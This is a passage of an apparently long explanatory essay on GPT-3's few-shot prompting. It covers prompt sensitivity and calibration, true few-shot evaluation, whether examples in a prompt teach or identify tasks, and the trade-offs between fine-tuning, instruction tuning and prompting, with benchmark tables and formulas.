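| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 50.9 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 92.7 |
| TREC: what type of answer does a question call for? | 18.8 | 26.2 | 88.8 | 84.8 |
| SNLI: does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 33.8 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 77.2 |
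| MNLI: the same, with other sentences | 32.7 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 52.7 | 60.4 | 54.4 | 69.1 |

On SNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 77.2% after training on 48 labelled examples, compared with 47.1% when prompted. A program with no grasp of English couldn't learn to judge implication from 48 examples, so RoBERTa-large must already have had most of what it needed. Schick and Schütze found a similar gap with XLNet, another model of that period. With 32 examples in its prompt, XLNet scored 49.5% on RTE, which is about chance, and 56.3% on CB. With their training method, which also used unlabelled examples, it scored 60.4% on RTE and 88.7% on CB.

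These gaps don't carry over directly to GPT-3. Gao and colleagues thought small models were probably too weak to use a prompt as well as GPT-3 could. Even so, RoBERTa-large's prompted score on MNLI was 11 points higher than the score *LoRA* reported for GPT-3. It seems unlikely that the small model was really better at the task, so a better prompt than the six-example one in *LoRA* would probably have raised GPT-3's score.

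The table also supports evhub. On SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning did no better than prompting, although the same model with the same labels could reach 77.2%. An experimenter who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### Prompts that aren't made of words

*GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-tuning, the method that changed nostalgebraist's mind that year. A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. P-tuning replaces some of the prompt's words with lists of numbers that don't have to correspond to any word, and training finds the lists that work best. The model's own parameters can stay fixed, so the result is close to a prompt written by an optimiser.

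Liu and colleagues tried this on LAMA, a test of factual recall with items such as "Dante was born in ___." They kept the model's parameters fixed and counted how often its first choice was right.

| Model | Parameters | Hand-written prompt | P-tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 33.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 20.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.8% | 54.4% |
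| MegatronLM | 11 billion | 23.1% | 64.2% |

With hand-written prompts, the 11-billion-parameter model did worse than BERT-large and barely better than a GPT-2 model 1/32 its size, but with tuned prompts it did best of the four. Some of the improvement may not come from recalling facts, because P-tuning trained on facts similar to those in the test and could have picked up which answers were common. But that would help every model, so it wouldn't obviously explain why the largest gained the most.

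This is awkward for one of nostalgebraist's claims. He had argued that prompting makes the benefit of size look greater than it is, because larger models are better at guessing what the prompt calls for. Here the hand-written prompts made it look smaller. Going from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 XL added 2.5 points with hand-written prompts and 7.9 with tuned ones. His argument may hold for other tasks, but the direction of the error can't be assumed. (How GPT-3's own scores changed with size is the subject of a later section.)

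Liu and colleagues then used the full training sets for seven of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, this time adjusting the models' parameters as well. GPT-2 medium averaged 63.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, 74.9 when fine-tuned with a hand-written prompt and 75.6 with P-tuning. BERT-large averaged 72.5, 73.1 and 74.6 with the same three methods. GPT-2 medium therefore went from 9.4 points behind BERT-large with ordinary fine-tuning to one point ahead with P-tuning. Researchers who had tried only ordinary fine-tuning had concluded that models like GPT, which process text from left to right, were unsuited to such tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning had failed to bring out an ability that the model had, which is the sort of failure evhub had described.

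WiC, the test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, was an exception. GPT-2 medium got 69.4% with P-tuning, compared with 74.9% for BERT-large with ordinary fine-tuning. nostalgebraist had said that OpenAI's WiC prompt for GPT-3 was severely suboptimal. The prompt may have been poor, but GPT-2 medium had 6,000 training examples and GPT-3 had only 32. ALBERT, also given 32, stayed at chance just as GPT-3 did. The shortage of examples seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the wording of the prompt.

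None of these experiments involved GPT-3, whose parameters OpenAI had kept to itself.

### Same examples, different order

Outsiders could at least use the API to test how much GPT-3's score depended on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues took ten sets of four labelled film reviews, put the reviews in each set in every possible order, and measured the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on SST-2 each time. Reordering the same four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, near the best that fine-tuned models achieved.

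Both prompts gave the same model the same information, so someone who ran only the first would have badly underestimated the model. Using up to 16 examples in the prompt didn't reliably make the scores steadier, and scores for larger versions of GPT-3 could also vary a lot.

This instability is hard to see in GPT-3's published SuperGLUE scores, because most of them are averages over questions that each came with a new set of examples.

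Much of the variation came from a tilt towards certain answers. Besides favouring labels that were frequent or recent in the prompt, GPT-3 favoured words that were common in its pretraining text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues measured the tilt by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being Positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They corrected for this by dividing the probability of each label by its probability for the meaningless input, and choosing the label with the highest result:

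$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{N/A}}}$$

Suppose GPT-3 assigns a review probabilities of 60% Positive and 40% Negative, so its uncorrected answer is Positive. The correction divides 0.60 by 0.618 and 0.40 by 0.382, which gives about 0.97 for Positive and 1.05 for Negative, so the answer becomes Negative.

This correction needs no labelled data and leaves the model unchanged, yet it raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. In one case, the model labelled far too many reviews positive, but raising the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model had separated nearly all the good reviews from the bad ones, but the standard way of reading its answers hid this. Unlike fine-tuning, the correction can't have taught the model anything, so the improvement is unusually clear evidence of hidden ability.

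The wording of a prompt matters too, even without examples. In a comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 draft, a user called janus described asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like documentation for the programming language Python. janus didn't say how many lists were in the test, but the differences are large. The best prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must have been able to sort much better than its 28% score suggested.

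Fine-tuning reduces this sensitivity but doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to classify SST-2 reviews by filling in a blank after each one. Its accuracy was 92.7% with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, 83.2% with those two words swapped, and 91.5% with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative.

### Who chose the prompt?

Because prompts vary so much in how well they work, trying several and reporting the best gives a better estimate of what the model can do. But finding the best prompt takes extra labelled questions, which a person with only five examples doesn't have. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much difference those extra questions make.

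They tested nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, on 41 types of fact from LAMA. For each type they had an average of 12 prompts and five labelled examples. They chose a prompt using only those five examples, mainly by cross-validation, which means hiding each example in turn and checking how well the model predicts it from the other four. For comparison, they recorded the average score across the prompts and the score of the prompt that did best on a larger set of questions.

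Prompts chosen from five examples were 5 to 7 points worse than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. Choosing a prompt was no easier with the full-sized GPT-3. Cross-validation found its best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random, and about one time in 20 the chosen prompt was about 40% worse than average. Part of the gap to the best prompt may be luck, since Perez and colleagues identified that prompt by its score on the test questions. But they got similar results on RTE, CB and WiC, where they chose between only three or four prompts.

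Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated how well language models learn from a few examples. This is compatible with nostalgebraist's complaint because the two concern different quantities. He wanted to know the most that GPT-3 could do, so any prompt that works counts as evidence, even if finding it took many labeled examples. Perez and colleagues wanted to know what performance a person with only a few labeled examples would get. The same published score can therefore underestimate what GPT-3 could do and overestimate what that person would get.

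The small models that beat GPT-3 had the same problem. One of them, ADAPET, fine-tunes ALBERT on 32 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task, but its developers had used extra labelled questions to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. It averaged 77.3 on the development questions, against 73.2 for GPT-3. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples alone, and used the first available prompt for each task, its average fell to 73.0, slightly below GPT-3's, although GPT-3's score had also benefited from labelled questions outside its prompt.

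Schick and Schütze had used no development set and kept the settings from their earlier work. Perez and colleagues generally doubted that anyone could design such an elaborate method without checking it on labelled data at some point. They recommended that researchers count every labelled example used for any decision, including the choice of prompt, and compare their method with a model trained on the same number of examples.

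## Do the examples in a prompt teach a task or only identify it?

The examples in a prompt can both teach a task and identify it, and the balance depends on the task. When GPT-3 translated Romanian, the examples could have done little more than show that the user wanted a translation. Later experiments with made-up labels found that large models also learn something new from a prompt, though it may be only a new name for a category they already know. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how transformers do this.

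The answer affects how to interpret GPT-3's scores. If examples only identify a task, GPT-3 already had the skill, and a clear enough instruction should work just as well. If they teach the task, GPT-3 could gain skills without changes to its parameters, which would be more surprising than any of its benchmark scores.

### What "meta-learning" meant

Brown and colleagues described pretraining and prompting as two nested loops, which together they called meta-learning. In the outer loop, training adjusts the model's parameters over an enormous number of texts. The inner loop, which they called in-context learning, happens while the model processes a single text with its parameters fixed. Some texts repeat a small task several times, as a page of solved sums does. A model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better, so pretraining favours that ability.

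The paper leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or recognises one it learned in training. Its limitations section describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts a general skill such as answering questions to a particular style. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill from the prompt. Brown and colleagues expected GPT-3's place on this range to vary by task. They thought it must have learned translation in pretraining, but that it probably learned to unscramble words and use invented ones from the prompt. They added that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

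If the model only recognises the task from the examples, any prompt that makes the task clear should work, and it may not matter much whether the answers in the examples are correct. If the model learns the task from the examples, correct answers matter because they show how to do it.

### Fifty sums

Brown and colleagues hoped arithmetic would show what GPT-3 could work out on the spot. They wrote ten sets of 2,000 problems and put 50 solved examples in each prompt. GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit additions, about a quarter of the four-digit problems and 9% to 10% of the five-digit ones. It also got 29.2% of the two-digit multiplications right.

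GPT-3 hadn't simply memorised the answers. A search of the training text for the three-digit problems found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also looked like calculation mistakes, such as failing to carry a one.

nostalgebraist accepted that GPT-3 was calculating, but couldn't see what the 50 examples were for. If it had learned addition from its training text, a prompt only had to indicate that the task was addition, and "no one who can do this task should need 50 examples of it". The alternative was that GPT-3 had a general ability to work out formal systems from examples. It could then also learn a fake arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else. The examples would matter in that case, but he thought such an ability would be astonishing in a language model and doubted that Brown and colleagues believed in it. A test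 on fake arithmetic would have helped to decide between the two, but the paper doesn't include one.

The examples did help, however. GPT-3 got 4.0% of four-digit additions right with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with 50. One solved sum can't teach much about carrying, so the gain from the first example looks like task recognition. The gain from the other 49 is harder to explain.

### One sentence of Romanian

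Translation is the clearest case of recognition. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. Brown and colleagues tested the model with an instruction alone, with one translated sentence and with 64. The BLEU scores below measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Direction | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Best supervised system they found |
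|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

A single example nearly doubled GPT-3's score from Romanian to English. Nobody can learn Romanian from one sentence, so GPT-3 must already have known enough of the language to score 38.6, and the prompt without examples failed to bring this out. (GPT-3 seems to beat the supervised systems from French and German, but Brown and colleagues suspected that better systems existed.)

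A score can rise this much with no gain in skill. Suppose a model scores 40 whenever it translates, but given only an instruction, it translates 60% of the sentences and continues the rest in the original language, scoring zero. Its average is 0.60 × 40 = 24. If adding examples to the prompt raises the share it translates to 98%, the average becomes 0.98 × 40 ≈ 39, although the translations are no better. BLEU isn't strictly an average over sentences, but untranslated sentences lower it in much the same way.

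Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested whether a better prompt could replace the examples. They had Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's API, translate from French to English. One prompt had only "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. In another, they introduced the translation as the flawless work of a masterful French translator.

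| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the colon prompt, Curie did as well with no examples as with ten, but worse with one. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the single example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue. They argued that examples mainly locate a task among those the model has already learned, and that GPT-3 often learned nothing new from them.

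This result covers one task, and Reynolds and McDonell couldn't fit 64 examples into a prompt through the API. With 64 examples, Brown and colleagues had reported 38.3 for their 13-billion-parameter model, which Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie, and 36.4 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, list Curie as the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Whichever model Curie was, 64 examples scored three to five points higher than the best prompt without examples. Some of that gain may come from matching the style of the reference translations, which would put it partway along Brown and colleagues' range.

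### Unscrambling words

Brown and colleagues' best evidence for learning came from five types of word puzzle that they thought unlikely to appear in the training text. Each type used 10,000 common words, and the few-shot prompt had 100 solved examples. The figures are percentages of words that GPT-3 recovered.

| Puzzle | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between the letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
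| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Move letters from the front back to the end | lyinevitab | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Since GPT-3 could hardly do any of these without examples, Brown and colleagues concluded that it really did appear to learn them from the prompt. But its Romanian score was also low without examples and jumped with the first one, and the prompt can't have taught it the language. Likewise, GPT-3 may already have had most of what it needed to strip symbols out of a word, but not understood from the instruction what to do.

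The continued improvement after the first example is somewhat better evidence of learning. The score for removing symbols rose by 22 points from one example to 100, while the score for translating Romanian to English rose by only one point from one example to 64. But German to English gained ten points over that same range, so steady improvement doesn't prove that a model is learning a new skill.

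The reversal puzzle suggests a limit on what examples can teach. A person would learn the rule from one example, but GPT-3 didn't learn it from 100. Tokenization could explain this, since GPT-3 processes text in tokens that average about 0.7 of a word and has no direct access to individual letters. But the other puzzles also require taking words apart, and GPT-3 made some progress on those.

The list-sorting test by the user janus is also evidence against the idea that examples mainly teach the task. GPT-3 did much better with a prompt in the style of Python documentation and no examples (76%) than with ten examples (50%), and janus argued that meta-learning can't explain this. A later OpenAI model, davinci-002, sorted lists of five numbers well with any prompt. On lists of ten, examples made it less accurate and the Python style made no difference, so that style may have helped only GPT-3.

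nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had a sorting procedure at all. He suggested that it had stored compressed memories of many programming tutorials, each with a short list before and after sorting, and that it blended them to produce an answer. That would explain why a prompt resembling a tutorial worked best. janus still thought GPT-3 could learn from a prompt, since it can continue a story in keeping with characters it has only just met, but considered this a misleading way to describe tasks like translation.

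### Recognition as inference

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave the recognition view a mathematical form. As Pan and colleagues summarise the theory, every document in the pretraining text has a hidden "concept" behind it. The model learns all the concepts in pretraining, and examples in a prompt are evidence about which concept applies. In effect, the model performs Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For two possible tasks, A and B, and $k$ independent examples, the rule is:

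$$\frac{P(A\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}{P(B\mid e_1,\dots,e_k)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(e_i\mid A)}{P(e_i\mid B)}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to one against the task being addition, and each solved sum is ten times as likely to appear if the task is addition as if it is something else. Three examples make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to one in favour. A fiftieth example would be useless for identifying the task, which was nostalgebraist's point.

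But the formula also suggests an answer to him. GPT-3 learned from text by both careful and careless people, so it has to infer which kind of writer it is continuing. If a careful writer always adds correctly and a careless one is right 80% of the time, each correct sum is only 1.25 times as likely to come from the careful writer. Ten correct sums therefore multiply the odds that the writer is careful by about nine, and 50 multiply them by about 70,000. GPT-3 could keep improving after dozens of examples without learning any arithmetic from them. This is only a possible explanation, but it could be tested by putting some wrong sums among the 50 and seeing whether accuracy falls.

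Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assumed that the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild conditions, a model can then pick up one of those tasks from a limited number of examples, even when the prompt looks quite unlike the pretraining text. In their setting, prompting is more about identifying the task than learning it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption, which already places the task in the pretraining mixture.

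### Wrong labels and made-up labels

If examples only identify a task, wrong answers in them shouldn't hurt performance much. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing the labels in prompts with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labeled "negative". The models they tested, including the full-sized GPT-3, performed only slightly worse on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs and possible answers looked like, and it seemed to matter little which answer went with which input.

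Pan and colleagues thought this was only half the story, because most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. They ran 16 classification datasets on four sizes of GPT-3 and on two other families of models, LLaMA and OPT, with three kinds of prompt:

- **Correct labels** in a natural wording, so that the model could both recognise the task and learn from the examples.
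- **Random labels** in the same wording, so that it could only recognise the task.
- **Abstract labels**, such as 0 for negative and 1 for positive, with no instructions. The model couldn't tell what the labels meant except by learning it from the examples, and Pan and colleagues changed the code for each test question.

With eight randomly labeled examples, even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about ten points. Larger models did no better, and more examples didn't help. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but scores with abstract labels rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the full-sized GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. GPT-3 was tested on only 150 questions per dataset, but the other two model families showed the same trends.

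This rules out a pure recognition view, since GPT-3 could not have learned from its pretraining text what 0 meant in a code invented for that question. But it learned little, because a model that already separates good reviews from bad ones only has to find out which group is called 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that this might count as an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new labels onto concepts it already has. Scores with abstract labels also rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

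Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that models use the link between inputs and labels, but differently from ordinary training. They class Xie and colleagues' theory as one of general-purpose learning, whereas Pan and colleagues class it as one of recognition. Both readings make sense, because choosing among a few known tasks is recognition, but it becomes hard to tell apart from learning when the range of possible rules is vast.

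### Puzzles in artificial alphabets

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, set models tasks in which knowledge of language would be little help. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros and whether a sequence of moves solves a maze. Four models from 2023 and 2024 answered them, including GPT-4o, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and about 1.89 million predictions per model.

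His definition of learning is strict. A learner $f$ has learned a task if its error is probably small on new questions, whatever distribution $Q$ they come from:

$$\Pr_{E\sim Q}\left[\mathrm{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $E$ is a set of questions drawn from $Q$, $\epsilon$ is the error allowed, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. A model that does well only on questions resembling its examples fails this test. De Wynter therefore changed how he generated the test questions, in steps, until they were quite unlike the examples.

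The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks for the models and for the best of three simple learning methods. De Wynter deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model could score at most 95% by learning the rule.

| Task | GPT-4o, best prompt | Four models, best average | Simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 95 | 94 | 87 |
| Is a vending machine's final balance correct? | 90 | 81 | 84 |
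| Is the number of zeros even? | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give this result? | 92 | 73 | 72 |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 77 | 61 | 72 |

de Wynter emphasised that simple learners beat the average prompted model on about half the tasks he compared. But they trained on 2,000 examples, and GPT-4o did better on four of these five with no more than 100 in its prompt. That comparison flatters GPT-4o a little, since it takes whichever prompt scored highest.

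Several results point to real learning from examples. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than a model should need just to identify a task. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but nearly caught up as he added examples. In one maze task with no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Guessing would get 50%, so a score of 9% means that most answers weren't in a form he could count. Part of the rise therefore comes from format, as in the translation example, but format alone can't explain the climb from 50% to 77%.

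Other results suggest that the examples don't teach the task. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example in its prompt had the answer "no", although such examples give little information about when to answer "yes". When the task was to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, the best average accuracy was 16%, and more examples hardly helped. Accuracy also fell as the test questions became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt made the model write out its reasoning.

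de Wynter concluded that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but not a robust one. The strict definition makes that verdict less damaging than it sounds. The simple learners also got worse when the questions changed, on every task but the one about even numbers of zeros, and fine-tuned BERT lost more than 30 points on Kaushik and colleagues' rewritten sentence pairs. Nobody would say that those models hadn't learned anything. de Wynter also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He expected them to do better but to have some of the same weaknesses, and by late 2026 the models he tested were well behind the best.

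### What happens inside the model?

Small transformers allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose every training task. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions. In problems of this kind, each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs from one function, such as $y = w\cdot x$ with a hidden $w$, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. When the training functions were too alike, the transformers could handle only functions like those in training. With enough variety, they switched to a solution that worked for the whole space of linear functions, including kinds absent from training.

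So a transformer can learn a procedure for fitting new functions, at least in this narrow setting, and whether it does depends on how varied its training tasks are. GPT-3's training text was extremely varied, but results on linear functions are weak evidence that it learned a similarly general procedure for language.

Recognition and learning also appear to be separate processes in large models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (ICLR 2026) links each to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Experiments that disabled heads and altered the inputs supported this division. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition between them are worse at using prompts.

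Researchers disagree about what the learning process computes. Some argue that the transformer in effect runs a training algorithm on the examples, and others that it selects from several algorithms it acquired in pretraining. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews these theories along with the Bayesian one and finds the question unsettled even for simple functions. Some of the transformers it discusses were trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples and appeared to use least squares, the standard statistical method. But they failed when the inputs in the prompt differed in kind from those in training, which a model really using least squares would not do.

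*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes pretraining as learning a family of procedures, from which the prompt selects one or fills in its details. On this view, a model can identify a task that itself requires learning. Given a list of reviews marked 0 and 1, it may identify the task as working out what the numbers mean, and then do so. It is still unknown how general these procedures are in models trained on ordinary text. The experiments on GPT-3 itself provide little evidence about this because they mostly used familiar tasks or new names for familiar categories.

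## When is it better to fine-tune a model than to prompt it?

Fine-tuning is usually better when a task stays the same, runs millions of times and has thousands of labelled examples. Prompting is better when the task keeps changing, when few labels exist or when the output is open-ended writing. This was roughly true in 2020 and still is in 2026, although prompted models have become much more accurate and much cheaper. The two methods also overlap more now, because developers fine-tune most language models to follow instructions before anyone prompts them.

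### The case for fine-tuning in 2020

Researchers who followed the standard approach in 2020 saw a pretrained model mainly as a starting point for specific "downstream" tasks, such as sorting reviews or answering questions. To them, GPT-3's scores from prompting had little practical importance, because anyone with a real task would train a model for it.

The most obvious argument for fine-tuning was accuracy. The best fine-tuned model scored 17 points higher than GPT-3 on SuperGLUE. Prompted models were also unpredictable, since reordering the examples in a prompt could make a good classifier useless.

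Cost was the other argument. A transformer like GPT-3 does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, and a few-shot prompt makes it read all the examples again with every query. With $N$ parameters, $k$ examples of $e$ tokens each and a query of $q$ tokens, the computation per query is about

$$C\approx 2N(ke+q)$$

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) calculated how much computation GPT-3 needs in a typical case, with 41 examples of 98 tokens each and a 103-token query. It needs about $1.4\times10^{15}$ operations to answer. By the same formula, a fine-tuned BERT-Large needs about $7\times10^{10}$, or one 20,000th as many, because it reads only the query. Storing and reusing the results for the examples saves GPT-3 most of the computation, but it still needs about 500 times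 as much as BERT-Large.

nostalgebraist drew the natural conclusion. In a 2020 discussion of his post, he wrote that he expected people would always prefer fine-tuning as a practical tool. He didn't hold the downstream-task view in full, because he admired GPT-2 mostly as a writer. But he took few-shot prompting for a demonstration, and the release of OpenAI's API surprised him. nostalgebraist later noticed that he had made the same mistake about GPT-2. On rereading the GPT-2 paper, he found that OpenAI had been serious about prompting even then.

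### What customers wanted from GPT-3

The early commercial uses of GPT-3 were mostly jobs that a fine-tuned BERT couldn't do, because BERT assigns labels and can't write text. Robert Dale's December 2020 survey, *GPT-3: What's it good for?*, describes companies selling tools that turned a few key points into an email, a product description into advertising copy, or a short job description into a longer one. A company could have fine-tuned a text-generating model to write emails, but it would have needed a large collection of outlines paired with finished emails, whereas GPT-3 needed only a prompt.

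Dale thought these tools worked because the user could accept, reject or edit each draft. He was much more worried about uses where the answer had to be true, such as an app that already used GPT-3 to answer questions about fitness. GPT-3 often gave correct answers, but a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell whether it was correct. He concluded that the more a job depended on accuracy, the less suitable GPT-3 was for it.

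This argument is partly about predictability, which is a weaker objection to prompting than it may seem. The output of a fine-tuned classifier that is right 95% of the time doesn't show which answers are wrong either. The classifier's advantage is that it does one fixed job, so its owner can measure the error rate on labelled examples and decide whether it is acceptable. The owner of a prompted model can do the same for a fixed job, but most of the products in Dale's survey produced free text, which is hard to score.

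Prices were also high. According to leaked plans that Dale reported, $400 a month would buy ten million generated tokens, or $40 per million. In August 2026 OpenAI charged $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, a far more capable model, according to ChangeRadar's price-tracking page, *OpenAI*.

### Fine-tuning once, then prompting

In 2021 and 2022 researchers combined fine-tuning and prompting in a method called instruction tuning. They fine-tuned a model once, on a wide range of tasks phrased as instructions, and users then prompted it for whatever they wanted. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, instruction tuning is meant to improve the model on tasks absent from the training data.

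Google's FLAN, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in September 2021, worked as follows:

1. They collected 62 existing datasets, such as translation, film reviews and tests of whether one text implies another, and sorted them into 12 types.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into plain instructions with answers.
3. They fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion parameters on a mixture of these.
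4. To test it on a type of task, they trained a version with every dataset of that type left out, and then gave it the instruction without any examples.

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples. But the same training made smaller models, with eight billion parameters or fewer, worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

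Victor Sanh and colleagues released T0 a month later, and it showed that a much smaller model could benefit if trained differently. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on many datasets, using a public collection of prompt templates, and held back four kinds of task, including sentence completion and the word-sense test WiC. Liu, Tam and colleagues report that on nine datasets of these kinds, T0 averaged 66.9% with no examples in its prompt, while GPT-3 averaged 66.6% with several dozen. A T5 model without the instruction tuning averaged only 49.6%, even with examples.

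FLAN and T0 were trained on academic datasets in which each question has a known answer. Customers of OpenAI's API mostly wanted text such as stories, summaries and suggestions, for which no single answer is correct. OpenAI therefore made InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in early 2022, by training GPT-3 on human judgements in three stages.

Contractors first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training reduces

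$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two responses get equal scores, the reward model assigns each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, its assigned chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. In the last stage, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

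People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, and people preferred InstructGPT to each of the resulting models nearly four times in five, so the choice of training tasks mattered too. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which favoured InstructGPT because it was trained on such prompts.

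Instruction tuning makes nostalgebraist's prediction hard to score. He was wrong in the sense that most users never came to fine-tune a model for each task. But prompting was convenient for them because the developer had already fine-tuned the model.

### Fine-tuning for two dollars

Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of the model for each task, and each copy of an 11-billion-parameter model takes up over 40 gigabytes. Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA avoid most of this storage because they train only a small number of values.

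Liu, Tam and colleagues developed another, called (IA)³. As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. (IA)³ multiplies some of these lists by a learned list of the same length, position by position:

$$h'=l\odot h$$

For example, multiplying the activations $h=(2,-1,0.5)$ by the learned values $l=(1.1,0,2)$, element by element, gives $(2.2,0,1)$. All the learned values start at 1, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and training then strengthens some activations and weakens others. T0 has about a million learned values per task, which take up 4.2 megabytes. One copy of the model can handle a batch of queries from different tasks by using the values learned for each query's task.

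They applied this method to T0, with the same settings for every task, and called the result T-Few. They trained it on as many examples per task as GPT-3 had in its prompts, between 20 and 70.

| Method | Parameters | Average on nine datasets | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with examples in the prompt | 11 billion | 49.6% | $4.5\times10^{13}$ |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 175 billion | 66.6% | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |
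| T0 with an instruction only | 11 billion | 66.9% | $1.1\times10^{12}$ |
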